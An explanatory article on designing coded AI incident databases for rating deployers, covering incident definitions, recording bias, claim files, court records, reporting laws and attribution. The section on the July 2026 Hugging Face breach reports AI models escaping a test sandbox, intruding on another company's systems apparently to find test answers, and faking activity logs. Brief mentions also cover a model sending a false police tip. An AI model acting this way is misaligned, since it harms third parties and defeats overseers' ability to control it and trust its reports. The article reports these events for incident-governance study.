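# How to build coded AI incident databases that can support risk ratings of deployers

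## What an incident record is and what a rating requires of it

An AI incident database collects records of events in which someone alleges, or an authority has found, that an AI system contributed to harm. The events range from fatal car crashes to invented quotations in court filings. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls starting work on one of the best known of these databases in late 2018 with aviation in mind, an industry that became safe by archiving and studying its accidents. The database was meant to help people learn from incidents. Insurers, buyers and regulators have since become interested in using the same records to tell which organisations that run AI systems are riskier.

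A rating is a score, grade or rank that an outside party gives to a named organisation so that others can use it, for instance to set an insurance premium or choose between suppliers. It is a claim about how often the organisation's AI systems do harm for a given amount of use. Incident databases contain only records, so a rater has to derive that rate from them in several steps, each of which can introduce errors.

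### From an event to a coded record

*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, the front page of the AI Incident Database, lists a case from September 2026 in which an Australian patient agreed to let an AI system transcribe a medical appointment. The system reportedly added a false claim of psychedelic-mushroom use to the patient's notes. A news article about the case is a source document, and the record is Incident 1695, the entry that editors built from it. The provider is the organisation that developed the transcription system or placed it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that used it under its own authority, here presumably the medical practice. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT.

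Coding an incident record means following written rules to assign it values from fixed categories. A coder might enter "false medical information" for the type of harm, "moderate" for severity and "patient's account, one news report" for the evidence. The codebook defines these fields and gives the rules for choosing their values.

Incident records are easy to confuse with the reports attached to them, but anyone who counts reports instead of incidents is measuring publicity. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed 962 incidents with 4,743 attached reports, almost five per incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to attach a later lawsuit or regulator's notice about the same event to the existing record.

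The database's deployer field also covers a much wider population than the organisations a rating is about. Atherton and McGregor apply "deployer" to whoever selected, operated or intentionally used the system, including private users, attackers and the operators of propaganda campaigns. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, groups 27 of the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026 under scams, impersonation and fraud. In many of these, the deployer by this definition is a criminal whom no insurer would rate.

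### Three definitions of an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reported that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. A year later, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues compared the main candidate definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) and found that they differed most on near misses, events that almost caused harm.

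Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) count an event as an incident if an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses an early example of near harm, in which self-driving Uber cars ran red lights. For an event to count as near harm, something outside the system must have prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this test, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not.

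The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses "AI incident" only for events that led, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". This category covers much more than near misses, because an event can be a hazard even if harm never came close to happening.

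The EU AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident", which triggers a legal duty to report. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not cover near misses.

The same conduct can give a deployer no recorded incidents under one definition and many under another. Suppose a fraudster clones a relative's voice and a bank employee stops the victim's transfer. AIID editors would open an incident record, but the event is at most a hazard under the OECD's definition and falls outside the EU's. Incident 1503 in the AIID, in which an AI system reportedly skipped and misannounced names at an Arizona college graduation, is hard to fit under any of the EU's headings. A rater therefore has to settle on one definition first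 and code near misses separately from harm.

### Four public databases

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which is compiled by hand. Members of the public submit articles, filings or official notices, and an editor checks for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system. One supporting source can be enough, and Atherton and McGregor state that the editors record public allegations without adjudicating them. Numbering had reached Incident 1697 in September 2026, and the database's *Chatbot developers* page now lists an Incident 1783. The number of live records is probably a little lower, because editors retire duplicates.

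The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, and later became an open public-interest resource. Its scope is wider than the AIID's because it includes controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. People can propose entries through a form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and staff review them against the repository's criteria. Staff are particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to the controversy. An older description in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies* puts the repository at more than 1,000 entries, so it is presumably larger now.

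The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is almost entirely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-tracking service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter, reclassify each event by the majority of its articles, and merge events that look alike. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate event, so a harm that returns to the news when a court rules may be counted twice. The AIM listed about 17,600 entries in mid-September 2026 and about 18,700 by the OECD's count at the end of October, an increase of about 23 a day. The AIID added 148 in three months, or fewer than two a day. Part of the gap is due to the kinds of events the AIM includes. The OECD's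 *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists, among the hazards of one September day, a warning about AI from China's minister of state security and a call for regulation from the UN's human rights chief, neither of which involves a deployer that could be rated.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID and uses a language model to code each one by risk, cause, severity of harm and other dimensions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the number of incidents so far at 1,600. Because the tracker and the AIID rest on the same reports, agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. The coding is also hard for people. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers independently rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance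 and 1 is perfect.

### What a count is made of

The number of records against a deployer's name is, on average, a product:

**recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × recording probability**

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, measured for example in conversations, decisions or miles driven. The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. The recording probability is the chance that an incident is entered in the database. Together these determine how many incidents the database can be expected to contain, and coding error then alters that count. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, make the same separation, which they borrow from epidemiologists, who also work with populations of uncertain size and patchy reporting.

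A risk rating concerns a deployer's incident rate, but the number of records in a database is the product of that rate, the amount of use, and the share of incidents that come to light. A chatbot deployer with 12 records and 40 million conversations could have had 3 incidents per million conversations, of which one in ten came to light (40 × 3 × 0.1 = 12), or 0.6 per million, of which half came to light (40 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 12). The first rate is five times the second, but the records would look the same in both cases.

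Exposure is the most familiar of the three factors. According to the AI Incident Database, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. A raw count of deaths would hide much of that improvement because people now fly much more. Few AI deployers publish a comparable measure of use, and finding a substitute is a separate task.

Differences in how likely incidents are to be recorded get less attention and do at least as much damage. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, note that coverage is skewed towards events that drew media or academic interest, and that the lack of a matching incident is not evidence that a risk is absent. Editors' choices also affect what gets recorded. At least fifteen of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 come from Kosovo, a country of under two million people, because Atherton noticed some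 election deepfakes there and then searched back through the local press. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country or at a company.

Deployers also affect the probability that their incidents are recorded. A company that publishes an honest account of its failures raises that probability, and a rating based on raw counts would give it a worse score for doing so. McGregor wants a blameless culture like aviation's, in which people report failures because the purpose is to prevent the next one. A rating scheme that penalizes disclosure could discourage companies from providing the records it depends on.

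### Three chatbot deployers

Consider three fictitious companies, each of which runs a customer-service chatbot, over the same year.

| Deployer | Recorded incidents | Conversations | Recorded incidents per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 40 million | 0.30 |
| B | 5 | 10 million | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 1 million | 1.0 |

A is the worst by count. Dividing by exposure reverses the order and makes C look more than three times as bad as A, though C may not actually be the worst.

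Chance alone could produce this result, so it is too weak a basis for a grade. If C's chatbot had the same recorded rate as A's, the expected number of records in a million conversations would be 0.3, and the probability of at least one would be about 26% (1 − e^−0.3, if incidents arise independently).

C's rate also depends on a single coding decision. If a second coder attributes the harm to a different company's chatbot, C's rate drops from 1.0 to zero, the best of the three. If the coder instead splits the event into two incidents, the rate rises to 2.0. The same mistakes at A would move its rate from 0.30 to 0.275 or 0.325, a change that would be easy to miss.

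Then there is recording, and how much a rater must know about it depends on what the rating claims.

### Claims of rising difficulty

The least demanding claim is about one deployer's trend. If A grows to 60 million conversations the next year and collects 18 records, its count is up by half but its recorded rate is still 0.30 per million. The recording probability is unknown in both years, but it cancels out of the comparison if it stayed the same, which is why Mengesha and colleagues consider trends more reliable than absolute values. If it changed, the trend can't be used to judge the chatbot. For example, a newspaper that assigns a full-time reporter to A might double the records with no change in the chatbot.

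Most published trends do not get even this far, because they have no exposure figure. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, cited yearly rises of 50% in AIID incidents from 2022 to 2024 as a sign of AI's growing potential for harm, but use of AI also grew enormously over that period. The OECD notes on the AIM's front page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share adjusts for the volume of news but not for use of AI, so the patterns in the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) are patterns of coverage.

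Comparing two deployers requires more than a steady recording probability for each. The two probabilities must be equal, or the rater must know their ratio. C's recorded rate is 3.3 times A's. If C's incidents are 3.3 times as likely to reach the database, the two chatbots are equally safe, and if the ratio is higher, A is more dangerous. The three rows of the table don't give enough information to determine the ratio. It could be that high if C serves hospital patients in a country with an active press and A answers questions about parcels in a dozen languages. But A's incidents could instead be more likely to be recorded if A is a household name and attracts reporters that C doesn't.

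Absolute claims, for example that A's chatbot harms someone once in every million conversations, are the hardest to support because the rater needs the recording probability itself. Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a hard lower bound on harm, which is right as long as the records are true, but in a database of unadjudicated allegations some will not be. An upper bound is much harder to establish. They asked how many conversations a year between US users and chatbots involved the chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A language model searching the AIID found two matching records for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The two records represented two cases, but the twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025, since three were composite accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users, and another three described safety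 tests. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than two orders of magnitude.

An insurer setting a premium from first principles needs the absolute claim. A buyer choosing between A and C needs only the comparison, and a regulator checking whether A has improved needs only the trend.

### Why malpractice claims and court decisions are the models

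Medical liability insurers and legal scholars were coding case files into data long before anyone kept AI incident records. A malpractice file holds a patient's complaint, a doctor's defence and the opinions of experts paid by each side. Insurers' coders usually wait until a claim is closed, meaning paid, dropped or decided, and then assign it an injury, a severity and a cause. Scholars who code court decisions work from texts in which a judge sets out the facts with the ruling already in mind. Both kinds of file come from adversarial disputes, and both leave out many cases, because many injured patients never claim and most lawsuits end before judgment. People use the resulting data to evaluate named surgeons, hospitals and judges.

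AI incident files have the same faults, some of them worse. McGregor points out that a company's candid account of a failure could help a plaintiff's lawyer, so the organisations that understand a failure best are the most reluctant to write it down. The AIID's editors tried to fill this gap by inviting developers and deployers to respond to incidents, but *From Incidents to Insights* found very few official responses. Malpractice files usually include the doctor's account, whereas an AIID record often starts from one news story and may never include the deployer's.

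## Choosing the sources of records and knowing what each leaves out

An incident enters a database only after somebody acts on it, such as a reporter who writes a story or a patient who hires a lawyer. Sources differ in what prompts people to act and in who can stop a case from going further. A rater needs to know both, because they determine which deployers appear in the data.

### News reports

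Most public AI incident records start from a news story. Reporters usually need a person willing to talk or a document that proves the point, and news editors are more likely to run stories about companies readers know. The database's editors or language models then filter the stories again. As a result, the records over-represent well-known companies and public bodies. A firm that screens job applications for other employers can make thousands of errors without appearing in the news, because rejected applicants seldom learn that software was involved.

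Novelty also affects which incidents newspapers cover. They will report the first chatbot that invents a refund policy but not the fiftieth, so each failure of a given type can become less likely to be recorded as that type becomes more common.

News articles usually identify who was harmed and which company was involved. They are poor sources for the model version and the number of people who used the system without trouble, and they are unreliable on what the company did afterwards. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) took 9,705 entries from the AIID, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor, with one media article for each. It used a language model to extract the reported responses and classified 6,893 entries. Its categories cover only what the press reported, so a company's promise to fix a system counts whether or not the company kept it.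 A rater who wants to give deployers credit for repairs needs another source to confirm that the repairs were made.

### Insurers' claim files

An insurer opens a claim file when someone demands compensation from a policyholder, or when the policyholder warns that someone may. Before demanding compensation, the injured person must notice the harm and suspect the right organisation. In the United States they usually also need a lawyer, and lawyers who work for a share of the award turn down small cases. Claim files are the most detailed source for a rater, but they are private, can take years to close, and exist only for deployers that buy insurance.

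The best-known test of how well such files track harm is the third report of the Harvard Medical Practice Study (Localio, Lawthers, Brennan and colleagues, 1991), which compared malpractice claims with an independent measure of injury. Reviewers read the medical records of a random sample of 31,429 patients hospitalised in New York State in 1984 and judged whether treatment had injured each patient and, if so, whether negligence was the cause. The researchers then matched these patients to statewide data on malpractice claims.

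The researchers found 47 claims among the 30,195 records located on their first visits to the hospitals, and 4 more among 580 records located later. The reviewers had identified 280 patients with negligent injuries, eight of whom had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the state, the researchers estimated that 1.53% of patients with negligent injuries had filed a claim, or about one in 65, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 3.2%.

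Most of the malpractice claims in the sample did not come from negligent injuries, so dividing total claims by total negligent injuries overstates the share of negligently injured patients who claimed. The researchers estimated that the state had 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims that year, a ratio of 7.6 to 1, which would put that share at about one in eight. If 1.53% of the 27,179 injured patients claimed, they account for about 416 claims, or 12% of the total.

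In a 1996 study, Brennan, Sox and Burstin followed up the sample's 51 claims, 46 of which had closed by then. The original reviewers had found no injury from treatment in 24 of the closed claims, an injury without negligence in 13, and a negligent injury in 9. Insurers paid at similar rates in all three groups (10 of the 24, 6 of the 13 and 5 of the 9). Permanent disability predicted payment better than negligence did.

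Such a mismatch has ordinary causes. Patients know that things went badly but often can't tell why, and some sue partly to find out. Others never learn that a mistake caused their injury. Both problems also arise with AI. A person refused a loan may not know that a model scored the application, and another may blame "the algorithm" for a clerk's decision.

A claims database therefore misses most harm and also contains much that isn't the harm a rater wants to measure. The formula for the expected number of records needs another term:

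**records = harmful incidents × recording probability + records of events that were not harmful incidents**

In the Harvard sample, the unweighted counts from the first visits give 8 claims for the harmful part (280 × 2.9%) and 39 for the added term.

### Objections to the Harvard study

Mello and Hemenway (2004), in *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem*, use the Harvard study and another large one to calculate that a negligently injured patient is on average more than 20 times as likely to claim as other patients. The raw Harvard counts give a similar ratio of about 22, with 8 claims among the 280 negligently injured patients (2.9%) and 39 among the other 29,915 (0.13%). Most claims still came from patients without negligent injuries because such injuries are rare, just as most positive results on a screening test for a rare disease are false even when the test is quite good.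 Mello and Hemenway argue that many people have overlooked this effect and wrongly read the Harvard study as proof that claims have almost nothing to do with negligence.

I don't need to choose between these readings to see the difficulty for a rating.

Both are compatible with the result that matters most to a rater, which is that a hospital can improve a great deal and see little change in its claims. Mello and Hemenway also derive this result. Suppose the hospitals in the sample had halved their negligent injuries from 280 to 140. At the same claiming rates, claims would have fallen from 47 to about 43. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about 7 in either direction, so nobody would have noticed the improvement by looking at the claims.

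The study's 1.53% figure is also based on eight claimants, which is why its confidence interval extends to zero. The reviewers used hospital records, and doctors may not record their own mistakes, so some of the "false" claims may have been valid. Studdert and colleagues, whose reviewers read insurers' files for 1,452 closed claims, judged that most did involve an error. The low share of injured patients who claim is harder to dismiss, because counting unrecorded mistakes would lower it further unless the patients affected were unusually likely to sue.

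Claim files are still the right basis for predicting what an insurer will pay, because the insurer pays for claims whether or not a reviewer would find negligence behind them. The same numbers become misleading when a buyer or regulator treats them as a measure of safety.

### Court filings and decisions

The complaint that starts a lawsuit names the defendant, describes the harm and may quote chat logs at length, but it gives only one side's account. Complaints over-represent deployers with enough money to be worth suing, in countries where people can afford to sue. Fewer complaints are filed against deployers whose contracts require customers to use private arbitration, so a company can reduce its presence in court records by changing its terms of service.

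Law firms' mistakes with AI are more likely to be recorded because the firms file their work in court, where opposing lawyers have every reason to look up citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Popchanovska and colleagues discuss, a US federal court sanctioned two attorneys and their firm for a brief that cited non-existent cases generated by ChatGPT. An invented reference in a consultant's internal memo may never reach a reader with a reason to check it, so a count of court records would make law firms look unusually careless with AI even if they weren't.

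Decisions are a much smaller and stranger sample than filings, because most disputes settle. Priest and Klein explained the consequences in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). In their model, each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning, and the dispute goes to trial only if the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant:

**(plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate) × sum at stake > extra cost of a trial to both sides**

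Suppose $200,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides $60,000 more than a settlement. They will go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 30 percentage points above the deployer's estimate of that chance. If the deployer's logs show plainly that its chatbot gave dangerous advice, the plaintiff might put the chance at 95% and the deployer at 85%, and they will settle. If the logs show that the chatbot gave no such advice, both estimates will be low and the plaintiff will drop the case or accept a small sum. The cases that go to trial are therefore mostly close ones that the two sides judge differently.

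Priest and Klein concluded that plaintiffs should win about half of tried cases, whatever the mix of strong and weak claims in the underlying disputes. For example, two deployers might each have 100 disputes, with the plaintiff having a good case in 80 of the first deployer's and 20 of the second's. If each deployer goes to trial four times and loses twice, their trial records will be identical.

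The 50% figure is for the limiting case in which few disputes reach trial and both sides have the same amount at stake. The stakes are often unequal when one side is a company. A deployer that fears a precedent or bad publicity has more to lose than the plaintiff, so it will tend to settle the cases it might lose and fight the ones it expects to win. Its trial record could then look excellent even if its product is dangerous.

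Published opinions leave out still more cases, because judges decide many motions without a written opinion and US appeals courts publish only a minority of the opinions they write, mainly those that settle a new point of law. Early AI cases raise many new points, but as the law settles, similar cases should produce fewer published opinions, and a count of them could fall even if the harm stays the same. Filings are therefore better for counting cases, though decisions are better for establishing what happened in a particular one.

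### Reports that the law requires

Mandatory reporting could fill gaps left by journalists and lawyers, but current AI laws do little to help rate deployers because most of the reporting duties fall on developers and the reports are confidential.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the deadlines are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law postponed chapter III, sections 1 to 3. Article 73 is in a different chapter and became applicable with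 most of the Act on 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed sections, so it is doubtful that the duty covers any system until they apply.

AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. ComplexDiscovery reports a date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponement also affects the part of the Act from which a rater would learn most about deployers, Article 26, which requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider and then the authorities.

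Article 55, already in force, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk. The obligations for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, and the omnibus left the AI Office's full enforcement role to begin a year later.

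California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the four events that qualify:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
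- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Late amendments narrowed some of these categories to events that cause actual harm. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests (text reproduced by Counsel Stack). From January 2027 the Office must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information, which won't identify the models involved (CalMatters, 2025).

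New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's law but has similar secrecy rules. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

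*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the federal government acted in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on live websites. The White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an official in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. These define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. They also cover near misses.

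| Rule | Who reports | Threshold | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems; main rules postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | No routine publication |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | No routine publication |
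| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised yearly report from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised yearly report from 2028 |
| US federal practices, October 2026 | Developers, voluntarily | Control incidents and near misses | Process still in development in October | No public register |

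### A breach below the threshold

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 shows how much can happen below these thresholds. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in its systems within hours. Days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with their safety filters off. The models escaped the test environment through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

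An official from California's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, which ruled out most of the definition. The deception clause is less clear-cut. An outside investigation found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and the clause exempts only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, while this one was designed to measure hacking. But the clause also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk, so the state's reading is defensible.

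OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but the public's information about the attack comes from Hugging Face, OpenAI and investigators whom OpenAI chose to admit. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. A coder could describe the attack in detail from these documents but would have no good basis for filling in a field such as "date the deployer first knew".

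Reporting thresholds may fall. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes wider incident reporting, which is not yet law. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, had four triggers for a report, three of which required no harm. The bill's sponsor has since revised it.

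These proposals would still leave out most deployers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting should cover the whole deployment chain, because the developer of an openly released model can't observe what happens when others run it. They also criticise thresholds based on computing power, which don't account for how much autonomy a system has or where people use it. US crash reporting is a more useful precedent for raters. From 2021 the road-safety regulator required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and published the reports with the companies' names.

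### Companies' own disclosures

A company can describe only the failures it detects, and it chooses which of those to describe unless the law requires otherwise. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Harm spread thinly over many users may never show up in a company's monitoring.

Detection can also be slow. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. A database that stores only the date of disclosure would place this incident in the wrong quarter, so a record should have separate dates for the event, its detection and its disclosure. The gaps between these dates are also some evidence of how well the deployer monitors its models, though only for incidents that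 it eventually found.

This source over-represents candid companies. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, and that others may have had failures they didn't disclose. Meta has since disclosed incidents too.

US securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about material events. Yet when Chincholikar and Chawla looked for 307 AI incidents in US securities filings, they identified only four (1.3%). The omissions may have been lawful, because an event is material only if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A chatbot that seriously harms a few customers may make no visible difference to a very large company's finances, but the same harm could be material to a small company. Securities filings will therefore tend to over-represent small listed companies relative to large ones,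 which is the opposite of the bias in news reports.

### Matching sources to claims

Pooling all these sources provides more records, but it makes comparisons worse if one deployer's records come mainly from lawsuits and another's from its own blog. Each record should therefore list every source and identify the one that first revealed the incident. A rater can then compare deployers within a single source and check whether another source gives the same ranking. The table relates the sources to the claims that a rater might make.

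| Source | What it can establish about an event | One deployer's trend | Comparison between deployers | Absolute rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News reports | That someone publicly alleged a harm | Weak, because coverage changes with novelty and fame | Only for deployers with similar public profiles and users | No |
| Insurers' claim files | Both sides' accounts and the cost | Good for claim costs, weak for harm | Good for claim costs among similar policyholders | No, though they can support a rate of claims |
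| Court filings | What a plaintiff alleges | Usable if contracts and the law stay the same | Only under similar contracts and in similar courts | No |
| Court decisions | What a court found | No | No | No |
| Mandatory reports | Events above a legal threshold | Usable if the threshold and compliance stay the same and the authority releases names | Usable under the same conditions, if compliance is also equal | Only for events above the threshold, with nearly complete compliance |
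| Companies' own disclosures | Causes and technical detail | Only if monitoring and disclosure policy stay the same | No | Only with audited logs and a measure of use |

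## Deciding what counts as one incident and which organisation it belongs to

A coder has to turn the source documents into records that a rater can count. The first step is to decide whether an AI system was involved, which can be hard because many documents contain hints of AI involvement that nobody has confirmed.

### Evidence that an AI system was involved

In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a criminal appeal brief that cited two non-existent cases. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the lawyer admitted not checking the citations well enough, could not explain them, and said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief. The court struck the citations and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel, but did not determine where the citations came from. Axis Intelligence's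 LLM Production Incident Tracker still listed the case among its 48 incidents and recorded generative AI as the system involved.

The entry broke the tracker's published rule, which excludes judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin. Axis says its screening process requires a model to produce an exact quotation from the document. As Newsroom America points out, a quotation can be genuine and still not support the category attached to it. Nobody outside Axis knows whether a model, a software rule or a human editor made this mistake. A second reader could have caught it by checking whether the quoted passage established that an AI system was involved.

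There is a decent argument for including the case anyway. Language models often invent citations, and a lawyer who used one has an obvious reason to deny it. If a denial is enough to exclude a case, lawyers who admit using a model will have an incident on their record, while those who falsely deny it will not.

An earlier Nebraska Supreme Court case, the divorce appeal *Prososki v. Regan*, supports this worry. The opposing party asserted that AI had produced the false citations. The court went only as far as "potentially AI-generated", according to Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026). Divorce.law reports that the lawyer at first denied using AI and later admitted it in an affidavit. A coder would need that affidavit to record the AI use as admitted, because the opinion alone offers only the opposing party's inference.

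So a coder should keep doubtful cases but hold them outside the main count, with a field for the status of the AI claim and the date on which it last changed. Four values are enough, and the AIID has examples of most of them:

- **Found:** a court, regulator or independent investigator established it. The AI Incident Database records that a US appeals court found ChatGPT had generated the false citations in *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*.
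- **Admitted:** the organisation or person using the system said so. In Incident 1658, a lawyer representing the insurer State Farm acknowledged using a legal AI tool called Irys.
- **Alleged:** someone with direct knowledge said so, such as a patient who has the chat logs.
- **Not established:** someone inferred it from the look of the output. In Incident 1813, the AI Incident Database describes five fictitious citations in a London housing case only as "suspected" of being AI-generated.

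The output of a detection tool usually belongs in the last group. Atherton and McGregor warn that such output may not be enough evidence to state as fact that AI generated the content. They also tell editors to keep describing wrongdoing as alleged if a case settles without an admission, and to reclassify or remove a record if the claim that AI was involved proves unfounded.

The harm needs its own status, because a company may admit that its chatbot gave certain advice but deny that the advice injured anyone.

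Databases apply different rules here. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists a Florida lawyer who told a grievance committee that they "may have used" AI. According to Vaquill, a legal AI company, the database's stated scope covers AI use "established or merely alleged". Its totals therefore can't be compared with those of a tracker that applies Axis's rule.

A rater can show how much the doubtful cases matter by calculating the incident rate with and without them. Suppose a law firm has three established incidents and two doubtful ones in 10,000 filings. Its rate is between 0.3 and 0.5 per thousand filings. If a rival's rate is 0.4, the rater can't say which firm has the higher rate.

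### Where one incident ends

The AI Incident Database (AIID) sorts submissions into incidents, issues and variants. An issue is a hazard that nobody has yet tied to a qualifying event, such as a published theoretical attack on a class of models. A variant is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident, with similar causes and similar harm. The AIID groups variants under the first reported incident on its public pages instead of listing them separately.

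Grouping identical failures into one incident suits a database meant for learning, since engineers learn little from the tenth. It is bad for a rating because a deployer's ten failures can appear as one incident.

Grouping events as variants can also favour some deployers over others. Atherton and McGregor advise against classifying an event as a variant if the system in either event is unknown, so two failures of an unidentified chatbot are more likely to become two records than two failures of a named product. A deployer could then appear safer only because reporters knew which software it used. For a rating, coders should count each event in a group of variants separately.

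Duplicate records, by contrast, inflate counts. Dates are unreliable for finding them, because AIID editors who can't establish when an event happened use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, of an article. Two records of one event may therefore be dated months apart. Coders should search for the people involved, the place, the system and the name of any court case, then compare the possible matches by hand.

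Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for entries on chatbots and self-harm and found 8 for 2024 and 77 for 2025, nearly a tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and composite accounts, one case involving one harm remained for 2024, and three cases involving four harms remained for 2025. A rater who used the raw entries would have reported a dramatic trend, but three cases are too few to establish one.

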